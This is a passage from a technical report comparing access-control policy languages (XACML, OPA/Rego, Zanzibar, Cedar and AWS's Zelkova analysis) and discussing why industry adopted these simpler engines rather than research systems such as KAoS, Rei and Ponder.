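OASIS, an industry standards consortium, issued version 1.0 of the eXtensible Access Control Markup Language on 18 February 2003. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) describes the common corporate problem the language addressed. In a large company, the IT, legal, finance and personnel departments each set part of the security policy, while mail servers, remote-access gateways and other systems each enforced part of it. Administrators configured every system separately, so changes were expensive and nobody could see the whole policy at once.

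An XACML rule has a target, an effect and sometimes a condition. The target identifies the requests that the rule covers, the effect is "Permit" or "Deny", and the condition narrows the rule further. Policy authors group rules into policies and policies into policy sets, and choose a combining algorithm for each group to turn its results into one decision.

The travel firm from the first section could write two rules:

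1. Permit bookings of economy flights.
2. Deny bookings that cost more than £500.

Both rules apply to a £620 economy ticket, so the decision depends on the algorithm:

| Combining algorithm | How it works | Decision on the £620 ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | One "Deny" settles the matter | Deny |
| Permit-overrides | One "Permit" settles the matter | Permit |
| First-applicable | The first rule that applies settles the matter | Permit |

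KAoS would have reported the overlap when the administrator wrote the second rule. An XACML author decides in advance how to resolve any overlap and may never learn that this one exists.

XACML's decision point can also return "NotApplicable" if no rule covers the request, or "Indeterminate" if an error occurs. The standard defines both deny-biased and permit-biased enforcement points, so whether access is granted in these cases depends on the application.

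XACML also has obligations, which the decision point returns with its decision and the enforcement point carries out. The standard credits the idea to a 1994 article by Morris Sloman, whose group later designed Ponder. The standard doesn't define what individual obligations mean, so whoever writes "send the receipt to accounts" must agree with the application's developers on what it involves. An enforcement point that can't interpret or carry out an obligation must refuse access.

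This works well for duties that the application can perform immediately, such as writing a log entry. Requiring the receipt is harder, because it doesn't exist until after the booking, and XACML offers no way to check later whether it arrived. XACML obligations also arise only from access requests. In KAoS, by contrast, a robot's breakdown could oblige it to notify its teammates even if it hadn't requested anything.

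XACML is wordy. OASIS's simplest example, a policy that lets anyone with a company email address do anything, takes 39 lines of XML. In February 2026 the OASIS committee published a draft successor, *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), which keeps XACML's model but lets developers write policies in formats other than XML, such as JSON. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, issued *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) 3.1* (2024) as a recommendation. XACML is therefore still under development, although standards documents don't show how many organisations run it.

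### The cloud providers' languages

Cloud companies rent out computers, databases and storage, and their customers have to state who may use what. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure each wrote a permission language for this. Slides for AWS's *Access Control Verification for Everyone* (2020) show a policy for a "bucket", or online file store. Without the JSON punctuation, it reads roughly:

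```
Allow  account 11112222333   s3:GetObject   my-bucket/*
Deny   everyone              any action     my-bucket/*
       if the request's network is not vpc-abc
```

The first statement lets one account read the files. The second denies all access to them from outside one private network. AWS refuses any request that no statement allows, and a "Deny" overrides any "Allow".

*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) points out that these languages work only for the provider's own services. This limitation also removes the vocabulary problem that ontologies were meant to solve. AWS decides what `s3:GetObject` means, writes the software that performs it and places the enforcement point in front of it.

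### Open Policy Agent

Open Policy Agent (OPA), created by the company Styra, is a general-purpose policy engine that companies can connect to their own software. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source projects for cloud software, accepted it in 2018 at its entry level, the "sandbox". CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces Open Policy Agent Graduation* (2021) records its promotion to the highest level and names Goldman Sachs, Netflix, Pinterest and T-Mobile as production users. None of these companies developed OPA, whereas KAoS and Rei have not been shown to have production users other than their developers.

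An application sends OPA a description of a request in JSON, and OPA evaluates it against policies in a language called Rego. The travel firm's spending rule might be:

```
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.action == "bookFlight"
    input.class == "economy"
    input.price <= 500
}
```

Every line inside the braces must hold. If the author adds a second `allow` block, satisfying either block is enough.

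Rego is based on Datalog, a relative of the Prolog that Rei used. As in Rei, variables make it easy to require that two values in a request match. Cutler and colleagues also say Rego is more expressive than their own language, Cedar. Policy authors can define new hierarchies, search through data and invent ways to combine rules.

But Rego has no built-in concept of permission. The word `allow` in the example is just a name, and the application's developers have to know to ask for it. If the firm wants bans to override permissions, the policy's author must write that into the rules. A policy could also return a list of duties, such as sending a receipt, but OPA would not check whether the application performed them.

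Cutler and colleagues expect that Rego's expressive power would also make a full analyser difficult to build, because no algorithm can determine in every case whether two Datalog programs are equivalent. Running time is usually reasonable but exponential in the worst case.

In August 2025, OPA's creators and many of their colleagues at Styra moved to Apple. In their announcement on the OPA website, they wrote that Apple already used OPA as a key part of the authorization system for its cloud services. *heise online*, a German technology news site, ran the headline *Apple acquires developer of the Open Policy Agent*, but Cloud Native Now's *Apple Buys Styra Brains, OPA Remains Open* reported that Apple was hiring the team, not buying the company. The announcement fits the second account because it mentions people changing jobs and Styra continuing to run a website for trying out Rego.

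CNCF already owned OPA, so the move didn't give Apple ownership of it. The project kept its licence, governance and maintainers, although some of them now worked for Apple. Styra began transferring its commercial version of OPA and several other tools to the project. Customers who relied on Styra for support had more reason to worry than users of the free engine. At the time, heise online counted 485 contributors to OPA.

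### Zanzibar

Google built Zanzibar to answer one type of question: does this user have this relation to this object? Pang, Caceres and colleagues (2019), in *Zanzibar*, describe how it handles permissions for Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube and hundreds of other services. It stores facts called relation tuples in the form `object#relation@user`. For example:

```
student:kim#professor@green
folder:exams#viewer@group:examiners#member
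document:logic#parent@folder:exams
```

The first tuple records that Green is Kim's professor. The second lets all members of the examiners' group view a folder, and the third places a document in it. (The real system uses numbers for users and a slightly different notation for some references.)

Developers add rewrite rules, such as "every editor is also a viewer" or "a document inherits its folder's viewers". To check whether an examiner may view the document, Zanzibar goes from the document to its folder, then to the group, and looks for the examiner among its members.

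Zanzibar can easily express the condition that OWL could not express, that professors may write only to their own students. But it does not support rules about attributes, according to Cutler and colleagues, so it has no natural way to require encryption. Encryption is a property of one message, not a lasting relation between a person and an object. The application would have to check for encryption separately.

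Much of Zanzibar's design deals with the order of changes. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a folder, then asks Charlie to put new documents in it. If a server in another country still has the old access list, Bob can open the new documents. Zanzibar therefore gives the application a token with a timestamp whenever content changes. The application sends the token back with later access checks, and Zanzibar uses permissions at least as recent as the timestamp. KAoS took a few seconds to distribute a policy change, which may be acceptable for robots but would give Bob time to open the documents.

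In 2019, Pang and colleagues reported that Zanzibar stored more than two trillion access control lists and handled millions of checks per second. It answered over 95% of checks within 10 milliseconds and had been available more than 99.999% of the time over the previous three years.

Google's use of its own system, Zanzibar, doesn't count as adoption under this report's definition, however large that use is. The design spread through open-source versions such as SpiceDB, Ory Keto and OpenFGA. OpenFGA's *What is Google Zanzibar?*, updated in August 2026, still presents Zanzibar as the pattern OpenFGA implements.

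### The professor rule in Cedar

AWS released Cedar as open source on 10 May 2023, according to AWS's *Introducing Cedar, an open-source language for access control* (2023). Unlike AWS's older permission language, Cedar lets developers define their own users, actions and resources. The rule about grades could be written:

```
permit (
    principal in Role::"ProfessorAgents",
    action == Action::"SendFinalGrade",
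    resource in Role::"StudentAgents"
)
when {
    resource.professors.contains(principal) &&
    context.encrypted &&
    context.directorApproved
};
```

Line by line:

- `permit` makes this a permission. The only alternative is `forbid`.
- `principal` is whoever makes the request, here the sender, which must belong to the group of professors' agents.
- `action` limits the policy to sending final grades.
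- `resource` is what the action affects, here the recipient, which must be a student's agent.
- `when` introduces further conditions, and `&&` means that all of them must hold.
- `resource.professors.contains(principal)` looks up the recipient's professors and checks that the sender is among them.
- `context.encrypted` is a fact about this message. The context is a record that the application sends with each request.
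- `context.directorApproved` is another such fact.

The Cedar policy is about as short as the Rei version and easier to read. It also refuses unapproved messages, which the published KAoS policy might let through. If the application sends `directorApproved` as false, the condition fails. If the application omits the value, Cedar cannot evaluate the policy and ignores it, then refuses the request because no other policy permits it.

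Cedar can be this simple because the application does more of the work:

| Question | KAoS | Cedar |
|---|---|---|
| Is the message encrypted? | An Enforcer describes the message, and the ontology defines encrypted communication | The application sends true or false |
| Has the director approved? | The message's description lists approvals, and the policy restricts who may give them | The application finds and checks the approval, then sends true or false |
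| Who are the professor's students? | The application supplies the facts, and a role-value map compares them | The application supplies a list, and the policy searches it |
| Where does enforcement happen? | The policy names the site | Developers decide where to call Cedar |

Both systems need application-specific code to detect encryption. KAoS also required the programmer to describe the result in a shared vocabulary, while Cedar lets the developer choose any name. If a second institute called the same fact `secureChannel`, neither institute's Cedar policies would work with the other's software.

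The Cedar policy could handle more of the approval check if the application sent a list of approvers and the policy checked that the director was on it. But the application would still have to establish that the approval was genuine.

Histories move to the application in the same way. Suppose that the travel firm suspends any agent with three missing receipts:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"BookFlight", resource)
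when { principal.missingReceipts >= 3 };
```

Cedar applies the sanction, but the application has to track when each receipt was due, whether it arrived and how many are missing. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes Cedar as stateless by design, which limits how it can enforce rules about the order of actions.

AWS's *Cedar Joins CNCF as a Sandbox Project* lists Cloudflare, MongoDB, StrongDM and Cloudinary among Cedar's adopters and maintainers. It also lists AWS's own services, including one that controls AI agents. CNCF accepted Cedar on 8 October 2025, more than four years after OPA graduated from the same foundation, so Cedar is the less established project.

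### Default denial and overriding bans

Cedar settles conflicts with a fixed rule. It permits a request r if

(at least one `permit` policy fits r) and (no `forbid` policy fits r)

and refuses everything else. The order of the policies makes no difference, and neither does their age or author. Adding a ban can never give anyone more access, and no new permission can defeat an existing ban. (A change to a policy's supporting data can do either.) Two departments can therefore write policies separately and still know what will happen when they disagree.

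Default denial also saves the policy author some work. To stop unencrypted or unapproved grades, KAoS split the registrar's ban on messages to students into three. In Cedar, the permission is enough, because no other policy permits unencrypted grades and Cedar refuses anything that isn't permitted. KAoS could do this too if an administrator chose its "tyranny" default.

If the registrar's ban remains in place, however, it blocks every grade:

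```
forbid (
    principal in Role::"Staff",
    action in Action::"SendMessage",
    resource in Role::"StudentAgents"
);
```

This assumes that professors' agents belong to the staff group and that sending grades belongs to the group of messaging actions. Cedar follows these memberships much as an OWL reasoner follows subclasses, but only for the request it is evaluating. It returns a consistent answer each time and gives no warning that the grade policy has become useless. Someone has to notice that no grades are arriving and add an exception to the ban.

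The fixed rule also excludes some legitimate arrangements. A KAoS administrator could give one policy a higher rank, and a Rei policy author could let federal rules override state rules, whether they permitted or prohibited an action. In Cedar, a federal permission cannot override a state ban, so whoever controls the state's policy has to change it.

Errors create a more dangerous exception. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar leaves a policy out of the decision if evaluating it causes an error. This is safe for a permission, but it can disable a ban. Suppose a ban covers recipients whose `suspended` attribute is true, and one student's record lacks that attribute. The ban fails with an error, Cedar ignores it, and a permission may let the message through.

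Cedar has a validator that can catch this mistake before the policy takes effect. It compares the policy with a schema, a list of the types, attributes and actions in the application. If `suspended` is optional, the validator rejects a policy that reads it without first checking whether it is present. The policy writer still has to decide what a missing value means, a problem that OWL's open-world assumption caused in another form.

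The engines compare with KAoS as follows:

| | KAoS | XACML | OPA | Zanzibar | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligations | A separate type of policy, with monitors and helpers | Returned with a decision for the application to carry out | Authors can return duties as data | None | None |
| Vocabulary | Shared OWL ontology | Standard format, with attributes that organisations can define | Any JSON that the application sends | Relations that each application defines | Types and actions that each application defines |
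| Conflicts | Found when an administrator writes a policy, then settled by rank | Settled by the chosen algorithm | Settled by rules that the author writes | Settled by set operations, such as excluding one group from another | Bans always win |
| If nothing applies | Permit or refuse, depending on the domain | "NotApplicable" | Depends on the policy | No access | Refuse |
| Published speed | Under 1 ms on average in 2004 | Depends on the product | 76 to 676 µs in one benchmark | 95% of checks within 10 ms | 4 to 5 µs in the same benchmark as OPA |

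The speeds come from different computers and measure different things. For example, Zanzibar's figure includes work spread across many servers, while the figures for OPA and Cedar leave out network traffic. But the speeds show that KAoS was not hopelessly slow at answering requests.

### Cedar's benchmarks

Cutler and colleagues compared Cedar with Rego and OpenFGA on three sets of permissions. Two came from OpenFGA's examples and imitate those of Google Drive and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The third is for TinyTodo, a small application for sharing task lists that the Cedar team uses to explain its language.

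For each size of test, they generated 200 random sets of users, groups and documents, with 500 requests for each, or 100,000 requests in total. They ran all three engines on the same type of Amazon server, with the policies and data already in memory, and checked that the engines gave the same answers. They timed only the decision itself. Averaged over all sizes, Cedar's median time was shorter by these factors:

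| Application | Compared with OpenFGA | Compared with Rego |
|---|---|---|
| Google Drive example | 28.7 | 60.4 |
| GitHub example | 34.4 | 80.8 |
| TinyTodo | 35.2 | 42.8 |

Cedar also slowed down less as the data grew. In the Google Drive example, the researchers increased the number of users, groups, documents and folders from 5 of each to 50. Cedar's median time rose from 4 to 5 microseconds, OpenFGA's from 89 to 219 and Rego's from 76 to 676. At the largest size, the slowest 1% of requests took at least 3 milliseconds with OpenFGA and at least 1.9 with Rego.

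Most of the researchers worked at Amazon, and the tests suit Cedar. All three applications depend on chains of membership, such as a user in a group within another group. Cedar and OpenFGA have built-in operations for these chains, but a Rego author has to program the search. Cutler and colleagues acknowledge that Rego scales much better if the application computes the chains beforehand, though this moves part of the authorization logic out of the policy. They also learned from OpenFGA's developers that its in-memory store was meant mainly for debugging.

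For many applications, the difference hardly matters. The median Rego decision in the largest Google Drive test took less than a millisecond, and fetching the data from a database or calling another server could easily take longer. The difference matters more when an application must check hundreds of documents before showing a page of search results.

Cedar gets some of its speed from skipping irrelevant policies. It can index each policy by the sender and resource it names, then retrieve only those that might apply, much as a KAoS Guard looked up entries in its table. Indexing made Cedar 10 to 18 times faster in tests where each user had separate policies. It did not help in the main versions of the Google Drive and GitHub examples, whose policies name no particular users or resources.

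### Checking policies at Amazon

AWS built a tool called Zelkova to analyse policies in its permission language. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes how Zelkova translates a policy into a logical formula and passes it to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. The solver looks for values that make the formula true, using built-in rules for strings, numbers and other kinds of data.

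Take the file store from earlier. Let A(r) mean that the "Allow" statement fits request r, and D(r) that the "Deny" statement does. AWS permits r if

A(r) ∧ ¬D(r)

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". To find out whether anyone outside the private network can read the files, the solver searches for a request that satisfies

A(r) ∧ ¬D(r) ∧ network(r) ≠ vpc-abc

No such request exists, because the "Deny" statement matches every request for these files from another network. If someone deletes that statement, the solver finds an outside request that succeeds. Kolovski and colleagues had subtracted denials from permissions in the same way when they translated XACML into OWL. Zelkova can also compare two policies by searching for a request that only one of them permits, which corresponds to Kolovski's change analysis.

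AWS's *Zelkova* reports that, five years after its launch, the tool was processing more than a billion solver queries a day. AWS runs many checks automatically, so that number doesn't measure how often people asked questions about their policies. All Things Distributed's *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning* (2019) describes continuous monitoring that alerts customers to violations of good security practice. Still, no semantic web policy system approached this scale of formal analysis in production.

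The problem underlying Zelkova is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. It is no harder than checking an ontology in OWL Lite, but the known algorithms can still take exponential time in the worst case. Zelkova's daily use shows that such a worst case need not prevent adoption.

AWS also spared its customers from writing formal logic. Users of Kolovski's tool had to think of a property to verify, such as "developers never write reports", and write it formally. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) describes how a feature that blocks public access to files avoids this step. AWS wrote the definition of "public" itself. Roughly, a policy is public if it gives access to anyone beyond a limited set of named accounts, networks or users. Customers turn the feature on with one click, and Zelkova checks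 their policies against the definition.

Another service, IAM Access Analyzer, works out who can reach a resource and reports this in short statements. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* describes the method. For the file store, one statement might be that account 11112222333 has access through network vpc-abc. The customer only has to decide whether that access is intended. The summary of the talk *Access Control Verification for Everyone* presents this approach as a reversal of normal verification, in which the user must write down the desired properties before the tool can check them.

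These tools provided several of the analyses researchers had hoped to get from OWL, but not its shared vocabulary. They work because every AWS customer uses the names AWS has chosen. If two companies used different words for a purchase, Zelkova would not help them match the terms.

### Restricting Cedar so that a solver can analyse it

Cedar brings this kind of analysis to applications outside AWS's own permission system. Its designers wanted the translation into solver formulas to be sound, complete and decidable. If the solver reports that two policies are equivalent, they are. If it reports a difference, some valid request and data would produce it. The solver can always reach an answer in principle.

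To achieve this, they left things out of the language:

- Authors cannot write general loops or recursive rules.
- They can multiply a number by a constant but not by another variable.
- They can match text with a simple wildcard but cannot use more elaborate patterns.
- They can search sets and follow group memberships but cannot define new kinds of search.

The solver still needed a rule about group memberships, that if team A belongs to team B, then B cannot also belong to A. Without it, the solver might report an impossible case as a loophole. Stating the rule for all possible teams would have made the problem undecidable. But any given policy can refer to only finitely many teams, users and other entities, so Cedar's compiler states the rule just for those.

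Cutler and colleagues give an example of a mistake that the analysis can catch. In TinyTodo, one policy lets anyone create task lists and view the lists they own, and a second policy stops interns from creating lists. A developer tries to replace both with a single permission that excludes interns. The solver finds that interns could view their own lists under the old policies but not under the new one, which excludes them from both actions. The developer has to limit the exception to creating lists.

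In tests on the three benchmark applications, translating and checking a policy change took a median of 45 to 134 milliseconds. The researchers also built a model of Cedar in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and used it to prove that bans override permissions and that Cedar never permits anything by default. They ran the model and the production code on the same random inputs, which helped uncover nearly two dozen bugs.

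The institute could use this analysis to find the conflict between the registrar's ban and the grade policy. It would use the solver to compare the full set of policies with the set without the grade policy. If the two are equivalent, the grade policy has no effect because of the ban. In Cedar, unlike in KAoS, the developer has to start the check for conflicts.

The institute could also ask whether its policies ever permit a grade to go out without the director's approval. The solver would search every combination of users, groups and messages that the schema allows and find none that permits this. But the formula represents approval only as the value of `context.directorApproved`. If a bug in the application sets that value to true for every message, the proof remains correct even though students receive grades the director has never seen.

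## Why did industry choose the simpler engines?

There seems to be no published account of a company that considered KAoS, Rei or an electronic institution and rejected it. Most companies probably never considered one. The best available evidence comes from people who sold, bought or standardised similar software, and from comparing systems that shared some of KAoS's disadvantages but not others.

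This evidence suggests that enforcement mattered most. Policy engines spread where a platform already intercepted the important actions and had names for them, but struggled where each company first had to rebuild its own applications. Difficult notation and disagreements about vocabulary also held policy languages back, but neither was decisive by itself.

### Six explanations

Writing the rules took effort. Expressing one English sentence in KAoS took about thirty lines of XML, and even OWL specialists could write a clause that didn't mean what they intended. Bradshaw and colleagues thought that logic-based policy languages generally assumed a strong mathematical background.

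Someone also had to connect abstract rules to running software. Ten years after Tonti and colleagues called this the critical problem, Bradshaw and colleagues wrote that programmers usually still had to do part of it by hand.

Organisations that wanted to share policies had to agree on what their terms meant. Rich Levinson of Oracle, a member of the XACML committee, described the difficulty in a 2016 email discussion, *NCCOE discussion and impediments (to XACML and ABAC adoption)*. In his experience, cooperative organisations could usually agree on a common format fairly quickly, but disagreement about meanings could delay them for a long time.

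Many companies may not have wanted fine-grained control, meaning rules about individual records, amounts or circumstances. Role-based control is coarser, and might let everyone in the accounts department open the payments system, for example. Permit.io, which sells authorization software, surveyed more than 200 developers for Bass's *The State of Authorization* (2025) and found that 86.6% used role-based control.

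The open agent societies that researchers had expected did not appear. *Agents are Dead. Long live Agents!* (Dignum and Dignum, 2020) reports that work on agents that could decide whether to join an unfamiliar system never got beyond proofs of concept. In most cases, researchers designed all the agents from scratch to behave as the system required, so they did not need an institution to govern agents built by strangers.

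KAoS and Rei also depended on small, grant-funded research groups, so a company that built its security on either risked losing support when the funding ended.

All six explanations fit KAoS, so it is impossible to tell from its history alone which of them mattered. XACML is a better test because it had only some of the same disadvantages.

### The XACML dispute

A consortium made XACML a standard in 2003, and several vendors supported it. It needed no ontology, and a company could use it to control its employees' access to its applications without any outside agents. If the need for ontologies, the lack of agents and dependence on one laboratory were the only obstacles to adoption, XACML should have done well.

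By most accounts, XACML's adoption was disappointing. Even a vendor's defence of the language, Helemski's *XACML* (2017), conceded that it had "yet to achieve widespread adoption", and Nordic APIs' *AuthZEN* later described its adoption as relatively low. But Axiomatics, which sells XACML products, claims that governments and critical infrastructure operators around the world have widely adopted it. None of these sources gives a count. They could all be right if XACML was common in a few security-conscious sectors and rare elsewhere.

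In May 2013, Andras Cser of Forrester, a firm that advises companies on technology, predicted that XACML was "largely dead". He based this on conversations with vendors and IT departments, and gave seven reasons:

1. Large companies had written their own authorization engines and had not widely adopted the standard.
2. XACML suited companies that managed all their users centrally, but companies increasingly had to deal with users whose identities they did not manage.
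3. When the decision point refused a request, the application might be unable to find out why.
4. In the cloud, an enforcement point might be able to reach the decision point only over a long-distance connection.
5. Programmers had no ready-made library for enforcement points, and the main sellers of packaged software had not made it possible to plug in an outside authorization service.
6. Companies could not rebuild their existing applications to hand over authorization decisions. For some mainframe programs, nobody understood the existing access rules well enough to try.
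7. OAuth, a simpler standard for giving an application limited access to a user's account, had become the usual choice for mobile apps.

The first reason mostly restates the outcome. The third and fourth concern XACML's architecture. Later engines avoided the fourth problem by running on the same machine as the application. The fifth and sixth are about enforcement. Cser credited OAuth's success to its simplicity, but he did not complain that XACML policies were hard to write.

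The post started an argument among analysts. *Analysts brawl over 'death' of markup language*, an article on the technology news site The Register, asked readers whether anyone really cared and noted that the site had mentioned XACML only once before.

In *Anyone can kill off a protocol*, Forrester's rival Gartner replied by distinguishing XACML from the broader practice of moving authorization out of applications. Companies had done this for decades with programs such as IBM's RACF, which checks access requests for mainframe applications, and would continue with or without XACML. Gartner also pointed out that vendors were shipping more ready-made enforcement points, and that some could translate XACML into the permission language built into Windows. A Gartner analyst predicted that by 2016, companies would meet 80% of their needs for fine-grained control by combining XACML policies with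 enforcement points they already had.

KuppingerCole, another analyst firm, argued that a standard protects companies from depending on one vendor's interfaces for 30 or 40 years. But it conceded that authorization products of this type require changes to application code and to how developers and architects think, which it called "a long journey".

The two sides disagreed about whether XACML had a future, but they largely agreed that the main obstacle was the work of rebuilding applications. Forrester thought companies would not do it, KuppingerCole thought it would take a long time, and Gartner hoped that ready-made enforcement points would spare companies much of it. All three firms sold advice on such products and none published figures, so their agreement is only expert opinion.

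### A bank that wanted XACML

Chris Swan gives a customer's view in *Authorization* (2013). He had worked in IT research and development at Credit Suisse, where many development teams left access control until the end. Applications normally kept their permissions in a table in their own database. A couple of years after launch, auditors would object that the controls were inadequate.

The bank wanted one authorization service for all its applications. It paid for a prototype from a start-up called Securent and offered a large application to try it on. Securent's product became one of the first major implementations of XACML.

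In 2008, Swan hoped that such services would become as common as company directories, the databases that list an organisation's users and computers. He worried that XACML standardised the format of policies but gave applications no standard way to connect to the engine. A common programming interface followed in 2009, but adoption still fell far short of his hopes. He blamed four things:

- Cisco bought Securent, and the product stopped advancing. Competitors then had less reason to improve theirs.
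- A large company might have thousands of applications to control, but a seller of packaged software might have only one. Sellers had little reason to support a service that few customers had, and customers had less reason to buy a service that packaged software could not use.
- Many applications needed only coarse control. Swan called fine-grained authorization "a minority sport".
- A company could build a service of its own that was good enough, and then had little reason to buy one.

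Vendors saw the second problem too. In *Is XACML the Esperanto of IT Security?*, Killeen (2013) writes that when analysts asked whether his company, EmpowerID, supported XACML, it told them "we will when application vendors do".

Microsoft's Active Directory had avoided this problem, according to Swan. Almost every company needed it to run Windows desktops, and once it was installed, other software could use it too. Authorization services had no such initial use and had to gain adoption one in-house application at a time.

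Swan was only one customer, writing about a project he had championed. But the bank had money, a clear need and a supplier willing to build what it wanted, and it didn't have to agree on an ontology or depend on a research grant. The obstacles he describes came from the software around the policy engine and from the option of writing something in-house.

### "Policies are local"

The 2016 email discussion began after the committee met staff from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, as OASIS's *Minutes for 31 March 2016 TC Meeting* record. The institute wanted to promote attribute-based access control, which bases decisions on facts about the user, the resource and the circumstances, as XACML does. Martin Smith, a consultant on the committee, suggested first working out why adoption had been "disappointingly slow". He proposed seven obstacles:

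1. Nobody had documented the business benefits well, ideally with measurements from before and after.
2. Senior legal, financial and security officers were not writing policies precise enough to turn into if-then rules.
3. The owners of reliable data about users had no incentive to supply it for access decisions.
4. There was no standard way to find and read the labels on a document or record.
5. No institution existed to settle what terms such as "physician" or "medical record" meant across organisations.
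6. Raw XACML was hard to approach, so companies depended on each vendor's tools.
7. Without a standard architecture, every installation was a custom job and therefore expensive.

Only the sixth concerns the language itself. The third and fourth concern getting the facts a rule refers to, a task Cedar later left to the application.

Hal Lockhart of Oracle agreed with most of the list but objected to the fifth point. He did not expect organisations to agree on such meanings, and predicted that no access control scheme requiring such agreement would be adopted. He wrote that, for the foreseeable future, "policies are local with rare exceptions".

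Lockhart also thought people were comparing XACML with the wrong alternative. By far the most common form of access control was ordinary program code inside the application. At the travel firm, a programmer could enforce the £500 limit with one line in the booking program. This takes almost no work at first, but when an auditor later asks what limits the firm has, someone must search every program for them. Lockhart thought the greatest benefit of taking policy out of the code was being able to identify it at all.

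Smith continued to argue for shared meanings. He replied that industries were already standardising terms for particular kinds of exchange, and that many access rules came from laws that applied to everyone. He said attribute-based control would lose much of its value if it worked only within a single company. Davis, a security architect at the US Veterans Health Administration, supported him, saying that most of his organisation's work now involved standard vocabularies and exchanging data with others.

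Steven Legg, another committee member, showed how a policy author could manage without full agreement on meanings. If one company records locations by town and another by postcode, a rule can accept "Melbourne" from the first or "3000" from the second. This is practical for a few terms, but the author must know both companies' data and write each match by hand, which is the work an ontology was meant to save. Lockhart later said he considered agreement on meanings very desirable and objected only to making it a condition of adoption.

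Health care shows that his prediction was too sweeping for sectors with strong reasons to share data. The prediction also doesn't explain why single companies ignored KAoS. A company could have written an ontology for itself without consulting anyone. But it would have had to do all the work up front, while one of the main promised benefits, easier sharing, depended on other organisations doing the same.

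The Veterans Health Administration also wanted more than yes-or-no decisions. Davis said XACML's biggest gap was that it couldn't pass obligations between organisations, such as how a recipient must handle labelled information. Rich formal governance was meant to provide rules of this kind, so there was some demand for it, though one organisation's wish doesn't show how common that demand was.

AuthZEN, a newer standard from the OpenID Foundation, requires much less agreement. It specifies how an enforcement point sends a question to a decision point and receives an answer. Olivier (2026), co-chair of its working group, emphasises that it is not a policy language. Each decision point can obtain its facts in its own way. David Brossard of Axiomatics, quoted in the OpenID Foundation's *AuthZEN Work Group Announces Authorization Interop Results* (2024), described it as a simpler, lighter protocol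 that drew on lessons from XACML.

### Ponder was easier and still faded

Ponder's low adoption suggests that difficult notation and enforcement were not the only problems. Programmers could read its policies directly. *The Ponder policy specification language* (Damianou, Dulay and colleagues, 2001) describes policies designed to map onto the access controls of firewalls, operating systems, databases and Java programs. Ponder also had obligations, which made it richer than most of the engines that companies later adopted.

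People in industry knew about Ponder. In July 2001, someone sent the XACML committee links to the research under the subject line *Pointers to Ponder & Morris Sloman & Co.'s work*. In 2013, Bradshaw and colleagues, who built a competing system, still called Ponder the most influential and widely deployed language of its type.

In the 2011 panel *The Policy Decade*, Sloman, Kephart and colleagues reviewed the ten years since a sold-out workshop at Hewlett-Packard's laboratory in Bristol. Researchers in 2001 had looked forward to common standards for managing networks, storage and security. The panel's slides listed many policy tools tied to particular products but no widely accepted standards, and they classed Ponder's successor as a research language. The verdict was that "Policy has not delivered" and would remain a niche research area.

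The slides also dismissed formal methods for refining policies and finding conflicts as too complex. AWS later used similar analysis daily in Zelkova, but AWS could hide the logic from its customers, whereas a university group had to persuade engineers at other organizations to learn it.

A company that sold network management software could include its own policy tool, so its customers got the policy language with the product. Ponder had no product of comparable reach, and its readable rules and clear route to enforcement were not enough to get it widely adopted. It is unclear from Ponder's case whether they would have been enough with a large vendor's support.

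### Rego was harder and still spread

By contrast, Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent (OPA), is difficult to learn. Its developer, Styra, calls the learning curve "a main barrier to using OPA" in *Why You Should Get Started with the Rego Policy Language*. Big Bang's *Rego*, documentation for a US military software platform, also warns of a steep learning curve.

The project's *Open Policy Agent Survey Summary* (2020) suggests less difficulty with Rego. Among respondents, 52% were comfortable with the language or considered their skills "okay", 27% needed occasional help and 16% struggled. However, people who had tried Rego and given up were unlikely to answer a survey of its users.

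OPA often controls Kubernetes, a system that companies use to run software across many servers. InfoQ's *Open Policy Agent (OPA) with the Project's Co-Creators* describes how it works there as an admission controller. Whenever someone asks Kubernetes to start or change a program, the request goes to a central component called the API server. The server can ask an admission controller whether to accept it. A company that wants to run only software from its own library could write:

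```
deny contains "image from outside the firm" if {
    some container in input.request.object.spec.containers
    not startswith(container.image, "registry.firm/")
}
```

A container is a packaged program that Kubernetes starts from a file called an image. The rule checks the containers in the request and reports a violation if any image comes from elsewhere.

The rule's syntax takes some learning, but the company doesn't have to build an enforcement point, because every request already passes through the API server. It also doesn't have to define "container" or "image", which Kubernetes already defines for all its users. Another company could use the same rule after changing only the name of the library. Kubernetes provided a first use for OPA, as Windows desktops had for Active Directory.

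Rego spread despite its academic roots. In 2009, Winslett complained in *Managing Trust-related Policies* that industry's policy languages were not designed for rigorous analysis or ease of use, and urged researchers to bridge the gap between XACML and the Datalog they preferred. Rego took its logic from Datalog, and one of OPA's founders had a doctorate in computer science from Stanford and had worked on declarative languages for 18 years, according to his author profile, *Tim Hinrichs*.

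| System | Notation | Who provides enforcement | Who defines the terms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAoS | Very hard without a graphical editor | Mostly programmers, for each platform | Each application's developers, starting from a core ontology | No known production use |
| Ponder | Readable | A compiler, for some existing systems | The system it controls | Influential research language |
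| XACML | Wordy | Mostly each application's programmers | Each organisation | Some large organisations, but fewer than supporters hoped |
| AWS's permission language | Fairly readable | AWS | AWS | In use throughout AWS |
| Rego in Kubernetes | Hard to learn | Kubernetes | Kubernetes | Production use in many companies |

The two successes in the table both had ready-made enforcement points and terms. They also arrived later than KAoS and Ponder, and had commercial backing. A free licence alone cannot explain OPA's advantage over XACML, because some XACML implementations were also available for public download, as Bradshaw and colleagues noted. The five cases differ in too many ways for a single cause to be isolated.

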